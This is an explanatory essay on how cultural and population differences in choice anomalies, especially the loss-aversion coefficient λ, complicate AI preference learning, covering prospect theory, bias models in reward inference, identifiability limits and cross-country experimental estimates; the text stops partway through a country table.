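# Differences in Choice Anomalies Across Cultures and Populations as a Problem for Learning Human Preferences

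## Choice anomalies and how a preference learner corrects for them

A preference learner is a system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or behaviour. Recommendation feeds use clicks, robots use demonstrations, and chatbot companies use comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers. Psychologists and economists have known for decades that people do not always choose what they value most, which makes the inference harder, and that many of these lapses follow a pattern. Some developers therefore build corrections for the known patterns into their systems, often using estimates from laboratory experiments. Those estimates may not hold for people of every country, age and income.

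Suppose a travel app offers a customer a coin toss. On heads she wins a rail pass that sells for $150, and on tails she pays $100. She refuses, even though the toss would gain her $25 on average if she valued the pass at its selling price. Two explanations fit her refusal equally well. She may care little for rail passes, or she may want the pass as much as anyone but give the possible loss of $100 more weight than a gain of the same size. The app should stop suggesting train journeys to her in the first case and continue in the second.

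### The anomalies and prospect theory

Economists measure such behaviour against expected utility theory, their standard account of rational choice under risk. A person who follows it assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest total. A choice anomaly is a regular departure from this theory. Random errors, such as occasionally pressing the wrong button, go in both directions and largely cancel over many choices, but an anomaly shifts choices in the same direction each time.

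*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) lists five anomalies that any realistic theory of choice has to explain, and three of them matter most for preference learning. A framing effect is a change in choice when the same outcomes are described differently, for example as lives saved or as lives lost. Probability weighting means treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The median participant in the paper's experiment valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, almost three times its average payoff. On the curve fitted to such answers, a 5% chance of winning counts as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain.

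People judge gains and losses against a reference point, the outcome they treat as neither. Two problems in the same experiment show how much their choices depend on it. Participants compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with a riskier bet, an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum. The median participant found the two equally attractive when the larger sum was $112, so it took $62 of extra gain to offset $30 of extra loss. In another version, Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, which kept the gaps between them the same but made every outcome a gain. The median participant then needed only $29 more in the larger prize to offset $30 less in the smaller one.

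Prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman had first proposed in 1979, captures this with a value function that has a kink at the reference point:

v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss (x < 0)

The exponent α is normally a little below 1, so each further dollar counts for less than the one before. Lambda (λ) is the weight on losses relative to gains. A value above 1 means loss aversion, and a value below 1 means loss tolerance, where a person gives losses less weight than equal gains and accepts some bets that lose money on average.

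The rail pass shows what λ does. Suppose that the customer values the pass at its shop price, and set α at 0.88, the figure that Tversky and Kahneman estimated. The win is then worth 150^0.88, or 82.2, and the loss 100^0.88, or 57.5, times λ. With λ = 1 the toss as a whole has a value of ½ × 82.2 − ½ × 57.5 = 12.3, and she accepts. With λ = 2.25 it has a value of ½ × 82.2 − ½ × 129.5 = −23.6, and she refuses. The switch comes at λ = 1.43. (The full theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight. At even odds the fitted weights are 0.42 for the gain and 0.45 for the loss, which makes the toss slightly less attractive still.)

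### From choices back to preferences

A preference learner has to run this calculation backwards, from the choice to the value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one scheme for doing this fits very different kinds of evidence, from comparisons and demonstrations to a person switching a robot off. One part of the scheme is the reward function, the numerical scores the learner uses to represent what a person values. The other is the bias model, the learner's assumption about how those values turn into choices, including errors.

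By far the most common bias model in AI is the logistic choice rule, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. For two options A and B it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r is the reward, and the rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows, the probability of picking the better one approaches 1. Economists have long used the same formula, which they call binary logit (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Developers also use it to train chatbots on human comparisons, typically with one fixed β for all raters and questions (Horter, Markham and colleagues, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026).

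The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior belief about which reward functions are plausible, uses the bias model to compute how probable the observed choice would be under each, and shifts its belief towards those that make the choice more probable. What it concludes about the person therefore depends on the bias model.

β describes only noise. Whatever its value, the logistic rule gives the option with the higher reward at least an even chance of being chosen, so it cannot represent a customer who wants the rail pass but refuses nine such tosses in ten. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, noted that the closest the rule can come to such a person is choosing at random. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) likewise found that no positive β correctly describes the systematically biased people in its simulations.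 Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Even if a model predicted this person's smoking well, it could still be wrong about what they value.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe one obvious remedy, which is to add known biases to the model of the person, and they warn that such a list may leave out important ones. For loss aversion and probability weighting the addition goes between the reward and the choice. Kwon and colleagues set the plain and the corrected rule side by side. In the plain rule an option's score is the probability-weighted average of its possible rewards. In the corrected rule each reward first goes through the value function v and each probability through a weighting function π, and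 the logistic rule applies to the result:

V(A) = Σ π(pᵢ) · v(rᵢ)

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

Because λ is part of v, it can reverse the order of two options, whereas β is outside v and affects only how consistently choices follow that order. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used the same construction with a logarithmic curve instead, which they multiplied by a constant for losses.

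The table applies the corrected rule to the customer's refusal, without weighting the probabilities. The learner starts with a 50% probability that the pass is worth $150 to her and a 50% probability that it is worth $50. The calculation uses α = 0.88 and an illustrative β of 0.1.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she refuses if the pass is worth $150 to her | 23% | 91% |
| Chance that she refuses if the pass is worth $50 to her | 79% | 99% |
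| Learner's belief, after the refusal, that it is worth $50 to her | 78% | 52% |

A single refusal is fairly strong evidence that she does not care for rail passes if λ = 1, but hardly any evidence if λ = 2.25, because almost anybody would then have refused. The observation and the prior belief are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the value of λ that the designer supplied.

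The learner can't always estimate λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, from its own data either. When every option involves only losses, λ multiplies all the values, and the choice probabilities depend only on the product of λ and β, which measures how consistently a person chooses. A consistent person with mild loss aversion can then have the same choice probabilities as an erratic person with strong loss aversion. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) encountered this problem when fitting prospect theory to choices between pure losses, and replaced the two parameters with separate measures of decisiveness for gains and for losses. Estimating λ requires bets that mix gains with losses, and records of clicks and ratings seldom contain clear examples of these.

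A correction can also adjust β. Horter and colleagues lower β for comparisons in which a language model detects a probable cognitive bias. Those choices then count for less, but the correction does not recover the preferences behind them.

All of this assumes that loss aversion makes a person's choices depart from her real preferences. Horter and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, but it is open to dispute. The customer might say that losing $100 really would hurt her more than winning the pass would please her, and that there is nothing to correct. Tversky and Kahneman proposed prospect theory as a description of how people choose, not how they should choose, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent need not obey expected utility theory. Either way, a designer still needs to know λ, the size of a person's loss aversion, whether to correct for it or to respect it.

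### Where the figure of 2.25 comes from

For three decades, the usual source for λ has been an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1992. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, 12 men and 13 women, none with special training in decision theory. The bets were hypothetical, and each student received a flat $25 for attending three one-hour sessions several days apart.

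On a typical trial, a computer displayed a bet, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the bet and each amount. A second set of seven amounts then narrowed down the point at which the student's preference switched. Each of the 56 bets of this type had only gains or only losses, so they could not be used to estimate λ. The estimate relied on eight other problems, six of which mixed gains and losses. In four of those six, students stated how large a win they would need to accept a 50-50 chance of winning it or losing a given amount. The median answers were $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150, or about two dollars of gain per dollar of loss.

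Tversky and Kahneman then fitted the value and weighting functions to each student's answers separately. The median λ was 2.25, but this summarizes the students' choices less exactly than its two decimals suggest. With λ = 2.25 and α = 0.88, a student would need a possible win of about $251 to accept a possible loss of $100, and more once probability weighting is included, whereas the median student accepted $202. Tversky and Kahneman themselves called estimating such a complex model problematic and emphasized the qualitative pattern. They were less worried that the students' pay did not depend on their answers, because earlier experiments, including one with several hundred participants, had found much the same choices with and without real stakes.

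Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, observed that researchers still cite 2.25 as the typical degree of loss aversion, although the original article gave neither a mean nor any measure of spread. They also noted that a series of simulations in behavioural finance uses the figure. AI researchers have since used it too. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, took it as their main human benchmark for loss aversion, even though their own protocol prioritises samples of at least 100 people.

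### Existence, average size and individual spread

The estimate of 2.25 could still be right, since a small sample can produce a number that holds widely. Loss aversion itself also has plenty of support, as about 94% of the 607 published estimates of λ that Brown and colleagues collected are above 1. But the case for a standard correction tends to treat three claims as one, though each needs separate evidence: that the anomaly exists everywhere, that its average size is the same everywhere, and that everyone within a population has it.

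The claim that an anomaly exists is the weakest of these, since it requires only that people in each population lean the same way on average. Tversky and Kahneman cited an early test for probability weighting, in which Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata offered master's students in Beijing bets so large that a session could earn them three times a normal month's income. The students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its average payoff or more, and Canadian students also overweighted small chances. But neither group showed much of the caution about likely gains that the Californian students had shown. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this difference to the method, because Kachelmeier and Shehata had asked for selling prices, which tend to be higher. All the groups therefore overweighted small chances, while their overall attitude to risk varied with how they were asked.

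Equal average size is a much stronger claim, and a fixed universal correction depends on it. If the average λ is 1.3 in one country and 2 in another, both populations are loss averse. But the coin toss for the rail pass becomes unattractive at a λ of 1.43, so the average customer accepts it in the first country and refuses it in the second. Such a gap is plausible, since the three analyses that *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) compares give pooled estimates of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 from the existing literature alone.

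A correct average can still misdescribe individuals. If half of a population had a λ of 1 and the other half a λ of 3.5, the mean would be 2.25, which would fit nobody. Tversky and Kahneman's students were a fairly uniform group, and 22 of the 25 showed the complete pattern that prospect theory predicts. They avoided risk when gains were likely or losses unlikely, and took risks when gains were unlikely or losses likely. One of the other three took the risk in only 16% of the choices about unlikely gains, compared with 78% for the whole group. Part of that spread must be noise, because the students' valuations of the same bet in different sessions correlated at only 0.55 on average.

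How similar people must be for a correction to work depends on its use. A company that wants to know which products are popular in a country may need only a good average for that country. A company that uses the same loss-aversion parameter λ in every market also needs the averages to agree across countries. An assistant that learns a single user's wishes needs that user to be close to the average. If it knows only that loss aversion exists in her country, it can infer the direction of the correction but not its size.

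## What a wrong assumption about bias does to the inferred preference

A correction of the wrong size can leave a learner further from the truth than no correction at all. Take a person who is exactly indifferent to a coin toss that would either win her an item or cost her $100. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every dollar count the same and leave the probabilities unweighted. Her indifference means that the two halves of the toss cancel out:

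½v − ½ × λ × 100 = 0, so v = λ × 100

Here v is the item's value to her in dollars. A learner that assumes λ = 2.25 infers that the item is worth $225. If she is actually loss tolerant, with λ = 0.8, it is worth $80. An assistant using the wrong figure would count a purchase at $200 as a $25 gain for her, although it would leave her $120 worse off. A learner with no correction, which amounts to λ = 1, would have inferred $100, an error of only $20.

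With λ = 2.25, an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12 has a value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 2.25 × 12 = −8.5, compared with 0 for refusing. Under the logistic rule, the probability of accepting is 1 / (1 + exp(8.5β)), which is 30% at β = 0.1, 48% at β = 0.01, and below 50% for any positive β. If 60% of people accept, as has happened in a real sample, the learner can't explain the result as noise. If λ is fixed, it can adjust only the reward function, so it has to add a spurious taste for gambling, worth about $12.55 per bet if β is 0.1.

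The invented taste for gambling also distorts the system's estimates for other bets. The system would value even a $1 coin toss at almost $12 for these people, so it would offer them one small bet after another. Dropping the correction by setting λ = 1 does not solve the problem, because the original bet still has a value of −1. The bet becomes attractive only when λ is below 0.83. At λ = 0.8 its value is 0.2, and a β of about 2 then gives the 60% without any taste for gambling.

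Larger bets would distinguish these explanations, but a learner that has only seen small bets lacks that evidence. For an even chance of winning $100 or losing $120, loss tolerance predicts that 98% accept, while the invented taste for gambling predicts that fewer than 0.1% do.

### Many explanations fit the same choices

A learner can't work out from behaviour alone which part of it is bias and which is preference, however much data it has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagined a learner that already knows what a person would do in every possible situation and must split this behaviour into a reward function and a bias model, which they call a planner. A pair fits if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces the behaviour.

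Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because there is a bias model that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the reward function is. Whatever the learner then does for the person is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the evidence.

The customer who refused the coin toss for a rail pass shows how strange the fitting pairs can be.

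| Explanation of her behaviour | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | The pass, at its price of $150 | Gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains |
| Empty | Nothing | Behaves as she does whatever her values are |
| Flattering | Doing exactly what she does at each moment | Always takes the best immediate option |
| Perverse | Not doing what she does at each moment | Always takes the worst immediate option |

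Most people would dismiss all but the sensible explanation as contrived, and a learner that prefers simple explanations might be expected to do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using a very general measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument has three steps.

If a bias model and a reward function together fit a person's behaviour, a program that contains both can produce that behaviour with one more short instruction, which applies the bias model to the reward function. The behaviour is therefore at most slightly more complex than any pair that fits it, including the sensible one.

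The next step goes in the other direction. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more lines are enough to build the empty, flattering and perverse pairs. "Value nothing and do this" takes hardly more code than "do this". With K for the length of the shortest program and c₁ and c₂ for small constants, the two steps combine into:

K(contrived pair) ≤ K(behaviour) + c₁ ≤ K(any fitting pair) + c₁ + c₂

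So no explanation, however good, can be much simpler than the contrived ones.

The sensible pair is probably a good deal more complex, because it contains information that the behaviour does not. Consider anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for goods. A sensible bias model has to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the sensible pair is more complex, a preference for simplicity would favour the contrived pairs. Nor can simplicity be used to separate the sensible pair from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and gets every choice backwards, since the two are about equally complex.

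The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann supported with qualitative arguments. The other steps depend on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible pair has a very short name. But the proof works in any ordinary language, and the result also holds if the measure of complexity includes running time. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the bias model doesn't help, since each contrived pair has one very simple part.

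In practice, designers choose a family of bias models, such as prospect theory with an unknown λ, and estimate within it. The theorem means that they cannot derive this choice from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions and point out that people must share some of them, since people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people within one culture disagreed about which choice was rational. A bias model therefore also reflects its designer's background, which matters for a system that serves many countries.

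Some conclusions hold despite this ambiguity. Suppose the person who was indifferent to winning the item or losing $100 is also indifferent to winning $80 or losing $100. Her λ might be 0.8 with no taste for gambling, 1 with a taste for gambling worth $10 a bet, or 2.25 with a taste worth $72.50. In all three cases the item is worth $80 to her, because it replaces $80 in an otherwise identical bet. The error in λ cancels out when a learner can compare an item with cash on the same side of the same bet, but few everyday records contain such a comparison.

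A recommendation feed has a harder task, because it doesn't observe the payoffs. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the results, while the system sees only the picks. The user misperceives a fixed share of successes and a fixed share of failures. If an option succeeds half the time, and she mistakes 10% of its successes for failures and 30% of its failures for successes, it appears to her to succeed 60% of the time. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user with an option that really succeeds 60% of the time. The paper proves that no method based on actions alone can tell these two users apart better than guessing, however many choices it observes.

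Biechy and colleagues also proved that a system can detect one kind of bias by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, whereas a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes, keeps choosing it. The test relies on the bias depending on the user's beliefs, so it can fail when the distortion is fixed. For example, someone with a fixed distortion who never mistakes a failure for a success reacts to the failures just as an unbiased user would. They did not model loss aversion, but a constant λ resembles a fixed distortion because it multiplies every loss by the same factor whatever the person believes.

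### How a small modelling error affects the reward

No bias model is perfect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a slightly wrong model can give either a slightly wrong reward function or a wildly wrong one. They studied learners that pick the reward parameters under which the observed actions are most likely. They measured the modelling error by how far the person's actual choice probabilities were from the assumed ones, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

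Their negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of observations, they could construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose reward function the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. In their example, the action is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter determines whether high or low numbers are better. The person values low numbers but hugely overrates a region around 1, which is so small that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's prediction. If the learner sees one action from that region, it infers that she values high numbers.

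As Hong and colleagues noted, this construction is adversarial, because it places the person's quirks at exactly the actions that the learner observes. They then looked for conditions that rule such cases out, and derived this bound:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between actual and assumed behaviour

The bound on the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters is linear in the divergence, so halving the divergence halves the bound. To halve the bound on the distance itself, the divergence must fall to a quarter.

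The bound assumes that a single reward function fits the observations best and that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity requires the logarithm of each choice probability to curve downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters change. This implies that if raising a reward has made an action less likely to be chosen, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues themselves found that even a simple navigation task can violate this assumption. In that task, going up is best when the reward parameter is low or high but not in between.

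The bound also depends on the constant c. When the choices give little information about the reward, c is small and the bound is loose. In the coin-toss examples, this happens when nearly everybody accepts or nearly everybody refuses.

Hong and colleagues used several simulated tasks to test how errors in the model of a demonstrator relate to errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, an agent could cross dangerous ground to a distant goal or stop at a nearer, less valuable point, and 30% of its moves did not go as intended. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future. In three versions of the video game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from how a pilot flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged the effect of their engines, and others were still learning. In all these tests, small errors in the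 model accompanied small errors in the inferred reward.

One test used flights from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A single imitation policy was trained on all the flights. As the learner's model was moved step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards this policy, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank with no sudden jumps. This is encouraging, but none of the tests involved loss aversion. Pooling the ten players also removed any differences between them, so the experiment can't show what happens when one model has to serve different people.

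Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, doubted that the positive result applies widely. They argued that many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody had established how often strong log-concavity holds. They also criticized measuring error by the distance between parameters. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the parameters greatly but doesn't change any rankings, while two reward functions with tiny values can be almost identical numerically and still rank everything in opposite order.

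Skalse and Abate instead measured error as a distance from 0 to 1, which is 0 only when two reward functions give the same ranking of all possible ways of behaving. By this measure, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a small error, even if the person departs from the model only slightly. If the learner is slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, the distance can reach 0.5, which means the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. These results are worst cases over all possible reward functions, so they do not show that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate acknowledged that restricting the set of candidate reward functions might avoid some of these cases.

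*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that a wrong β does not change the inferred ranking, because it only multiplies all the rewards by the same positive factor. A wrong λ, however, can reverse the order of two options.

In the first coin toss, the error in the item's inferred value is 100 × (assumed λ − true λ), so a mistake of 0.1 in λ changes the value by $10. The error grows in proportion to the mistake, with no sudden jump, which is the pattern Hong and colleagues hoped for. But it can still be large: assuming a λ of 2.25 for someone whose true λ is 0.8 produces an error of $145. Refining the inference method will not reduce that error if the person differs from the sample that supplied the 2.25.

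### When a modelled bias helps

A bias can also make preferences easier to infer if the learner models it correctly. Chan and colleagues showed this in simulation, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, each with adjustable strength, in 20 small random environments. The learner knew the exact kind and strength of the bias and had to infer the rewards. With enough data, it did better with seven of the eight biases, for at least one strength of each, than with a perfectly rational person.

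A driving example shows why. Suppose a car must merge into traffic, and the learner wants to know how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans well ahead merges in much the same way whatever her preference, so her driving reveals almost nothing about it. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by going off the road if she cares a lot about speed and merges normally if she doesn't, so whether she makes that mistake reveals her preference. In the simulation, a driver who planned only three steps ahead revealed about half of the information there was to learn about her reward function, while one who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none.

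Loss aversion, the bias that matters most here, was the exception among the eight. In the logarithmic form tested, it did not improve inference over the rational case at any strength. Designers therefore can't count on it to make people's preferences easier to infer.

Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored her behaviour and kept its prior belief. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias did better than one that assumed only noise, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong.

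Building a standard λ into every system would not always improve the inferred preference. In the coin toss for the item, a learner that assumes 2.25 comes closer to the item's true value than one that assumes 1 only if the person's λ is above 1.625, the midpoint between the two. Of the pooled estimates from the existing literature, 1.96 is above this midpoint, and 1.31 and 1.07 are below it. If either of the lower two is right, assuming 2.25 gives a less accurate value than assuming 1 for the average person in this example, even though that person is loss averse.

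### Whether loss aversion should be removed at all

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to the assumption that loss aversion is a distortion. One explanation of the customer's refusal is that she values a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained, but a bias makes her weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily when she chooses. Another is that losses really do matter 2.25 times as much to her and she chooses without bias. Both explanations predict the same choice for every bet, so no amount of betting data can show which is right. But an assistant that corrects for the bias would accept the toss for the rail pass on her behalf, while one that treats the extra weight as part of her preferences would refuse it.

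Many behavioural economists share the view of Horter and colleagues that biases hide a person's true preferences. The best-known version comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who call a decision bad if people would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This view fits some cases very well. When energy suppliers sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to find the cheapest one, and few people would say that they prefer to pay more.

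The rival view is that losses really do hurt more than equal gains please, so the extra weight on losses belongs in the customer's reward function. Which view is right for her depends on how she would feel after losing the toss. If the loss would trouble her no more than an equal gain would please her, she refused because she wrongly predicted her feelings, and refusing was a mistake even by her own standards.

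Asking her may not settle the matter. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, pointed out that people's judgements of their own happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about. Their main objection is that the search for an undistorted preference treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe the shell in detail but don't explain how the agent inside thinks, or why its preferences should be consistent.

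Their example is a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and said for which of the same sums they would sell it. Both groups could end up with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, presumably because the sellers thought of giving up the mug as a loss. A learner that treats this difference as an inconsistency still cannot tell whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high. Infante and colleagues see no reason to suppose that a correct figure exists.

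*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for true preferences against this charge. It argues that the idea requires only a standard of coherence that a person's preferences ought to meet, not a hidden agent who reasons perfectly. This removes the psychological objection, but it helps less in determining how much someone values the mug, since always valuing it at $3.12 would be as coherent as always valuing it at $7.12.

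The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009. It counts one option as better than a second only if people never choose the second when both are available, however the choice is presented. If the two median figures belonged to one person, the rule would rank the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum over $7.12. It would not rank the mug against sums in between. A preference learner that followed the rule would report a range and leave the decision to the person whenever a price fell inside it.

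*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows that, under plausible assumptions, people who choose the same way in every frame reveal their preferences, but people whose choices change with the frame do not. This limits what can be learned about a whole population. At a hypothetical firm, 50% of workers join the pension plan if they have to sign up, and 86% join if the firm enrols them unless they object. If nobody defies the default, 50% join either way, 14% decline either way, and 36% follow the default. Among the consistent workers, 78% want the plan, but the share among all workers could be anywhere from 50% to 86%, depending on what the 36% want.

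Goldin and Reck argue that narrowing that range requires knowing how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. A learner that extends the 78% to everyone assumes that the two are unrelated. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, the workers who follow the default have less money to spare and more reason to stay out of the plan.

The case of a poor household tests all of these views. Suppose it has $100 for this month's food and needs $90 to avoid going hungry. Somebody offers it an even chance of winning $50 or losing $20. The bet would gain $15 on average, and even with λ at 2.25 its value is positive, at 2.5. The household refuses because a loss would leave it with $80, which is less than it needs.

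A learner that treats every λ above 1 as a mistake would conclude that the household really wants this bet. An assistant acting on that conclusion would accept the bet, and half the time the family would go hungry. But refusing is not a mistake by Sunstein and Thaler's test, because the household would still refuse with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. The learner therefore cannot infer an error from λ alone.

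The refusal may not be a choice anomaly. Suppose that each dollar above $90 is worth 1 unit of utility to the household and each dollar below it is worth 5, because those dollars buy the food that prevents hunger. Winning then adds 50 units, and losing takes away 10 for the first ten dollars and 50 for the next ten. The toss is worth ½ × 50 − ½ × 60 = −5. This household follows expected utility theory, but its choice on this bet doesn't distinguish it from a household with a λ of 3.

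A learner that treats the weight on losses as a real preference gives the right advice this month, but may not next month if the household has $200. A loss of $20 would then no longer threaten anyone's meals, and the toss would be worth $15 to the household. The learner would still advise against it because it keeps λ fixed at 3.

The rules based on consistency do fairly well here. If the household refuses the bet under every description of the toss, both Bernheim and Rangel's rule and Goldin and Reck's approach count the refusal as a genuine preference. If its answer changes with the wording, neither can identify what this household wants. Infante and colleagues' objection has less force here than with the mug, since going hungry, much like paying too much for electricity, is bad on almost any view. A designer could therefore advise against the bet without any theory of the household's inner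 preferences.

Changing the household's budget would show why it refuses. If the cause is fear of hunger, it should accept with $200. If the cause is loss aversion relative to whatever it currently has, it should refuse at either budget. A single measurement of λ can't distinguish the two causes. Two populations could therefore value food and money identically and still produce different estimates of λ, only because one lives closer to hunger.

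## Experiments on risk and loss in many countries

Economists and psychologists have given the same gambles to people in dozens of countries. The anomalies that prospect theory describes appear in almost all of them, but vary considerably in size. Nearly all the participants were students or educated volunteers, so these experiments compare similar people in different countries rather than whole populations.

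### The original questions in 19 countries

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper proposing prospect theory relied on short questionnaires given to students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. Each question offered two options with stated sums and probabilities, and 64 to 141 people answered it. In 2020 an international team published a replication with 4,098 participants in 19 countries. The team kept 17 of the 20 questions, offered them in 13 languages and converted the sums into current local money.

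With all the countries pooled, the answers reproduced the 1979 result on 16 of the 17 questions, or 94%. When the team tested each country separately, it found a significant effect in the original direction in 247 of 304 cases, or 81%. Some of the 57 failures may reflect small samples rather than real differences, since four countries had fewer than 150 participants. Success rates varied more between questions (15% to 100%) than between countries (69% to 94%).

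Most of the failures involved the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. The reflection effect appeared in 73% of the relevant tests. The certainty effect, an extra preference for guaranteed outcomes, appeared in all 19 countries.

In the single-country tests, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979, so a correction fitted to the 1979 answers would usually be too strong. On every question, effect sizes also varied between countries by more than chance would produce. But prospect theory identifies its anomalies by comparing answers to pairs of questions, and four of the 13 comparisons of this kind showed no significant differences between countries. These four included two of the three comparisons for the certainty effect. For some anomalies, a correction of the same strength might therefore suit several countries.

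The replication tested patterns of choice and did not estimate λ, the coefficient of loss aversion. Its sample was also narrow. Fourteen of the 19 countries were European, none was in Africa or South Asia, and two thirds of the participants had a university education.

### Paid lotteries in 30 countries

L'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, did estimate λ, and in a wider range of countries. They ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries, including India, Cambodia, Nicaragua and four African countries. The students made their choices with pen and paper for about an hour, and the experimenters then paid out one choice picked at random. Someone who always took the option with the higher average payoff would have earned about €18, including €4 for turning up.

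To make the stakes comparable, l'Haridon and Vieider converted them at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. A €20 prize in France became 120 birr in Ethiopia. Such conversions are imprecise, but in pilot sessions, raising or lowering the stakes by up to 20% did not change the estimated attitudes to risk.

The experiment used 28 lotteries, of which 14 offered only gains, 13 only losses and one both. As in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, students chose between each lottery, except the mixed one, and a series of sure amounts, which showed how much the lottery was worth to them. The experimenters deducted any losses from money they had given the students beforehand.

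L'Haridon and Vieider used the unmixed lotteries to measure how students weighted probabilities. Their preferred model lets every euro count the same and gives a probability p the weight

w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^s)

The number s measures sensitivity to probability. When s and b are both 1, each weight equals the probability itself. When s is lower, people react strongly to the steps from impossible to unlikely and from likely to certain, but only weakly to changes in between. A higher b reduces every weight, which amounts to pessimism about gains, because the person gives less weight to winning, and optimism about losses.

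The mixed lottery then gave λ. Each student considered an even chance of winning a fixed sum x or losing a sum y, and the experimenters varied y to find the largest loss that the student would risk. At that point the two halves of the lottery cancel out, so

λ = w⁺(½) · x / (w⁻(½) · y)

where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses.

For the whole sample, λ was 1.94, and s was 0.60 for gains and 0.64 for losses. With the fitted weights, a student with these average values would accept a gamble with an even chance of winning €20 or losing a fixed amount, as long as that amount was no more than about €10.50. L'Haridon and Vieider found loss aversion and reduced sensitivity to probability in all 30 countries.

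The sizes differed considerably. Their *Supplement to "All over the map"* (2019) estimates λ separately for each country, and the table gives the values for male students in ten of them. The last column comes from a second model, in which each additional euro can count for more or less than the one before.

| Country | λ if every euro counts the same | λ if the value of money can curve |
|---|---|---|
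| Germany | 1.47 | 1.11 |
| United States | 1.61 | 1.31 |
| China | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Vietnam | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Peru | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| Ethiopia | 2.46 | 2.23 |
| India | 2.52 | 1.92 |
| Nigeria | 2.75 | 2.81 |
| United Kingdom | 2.86 | 2.25 |
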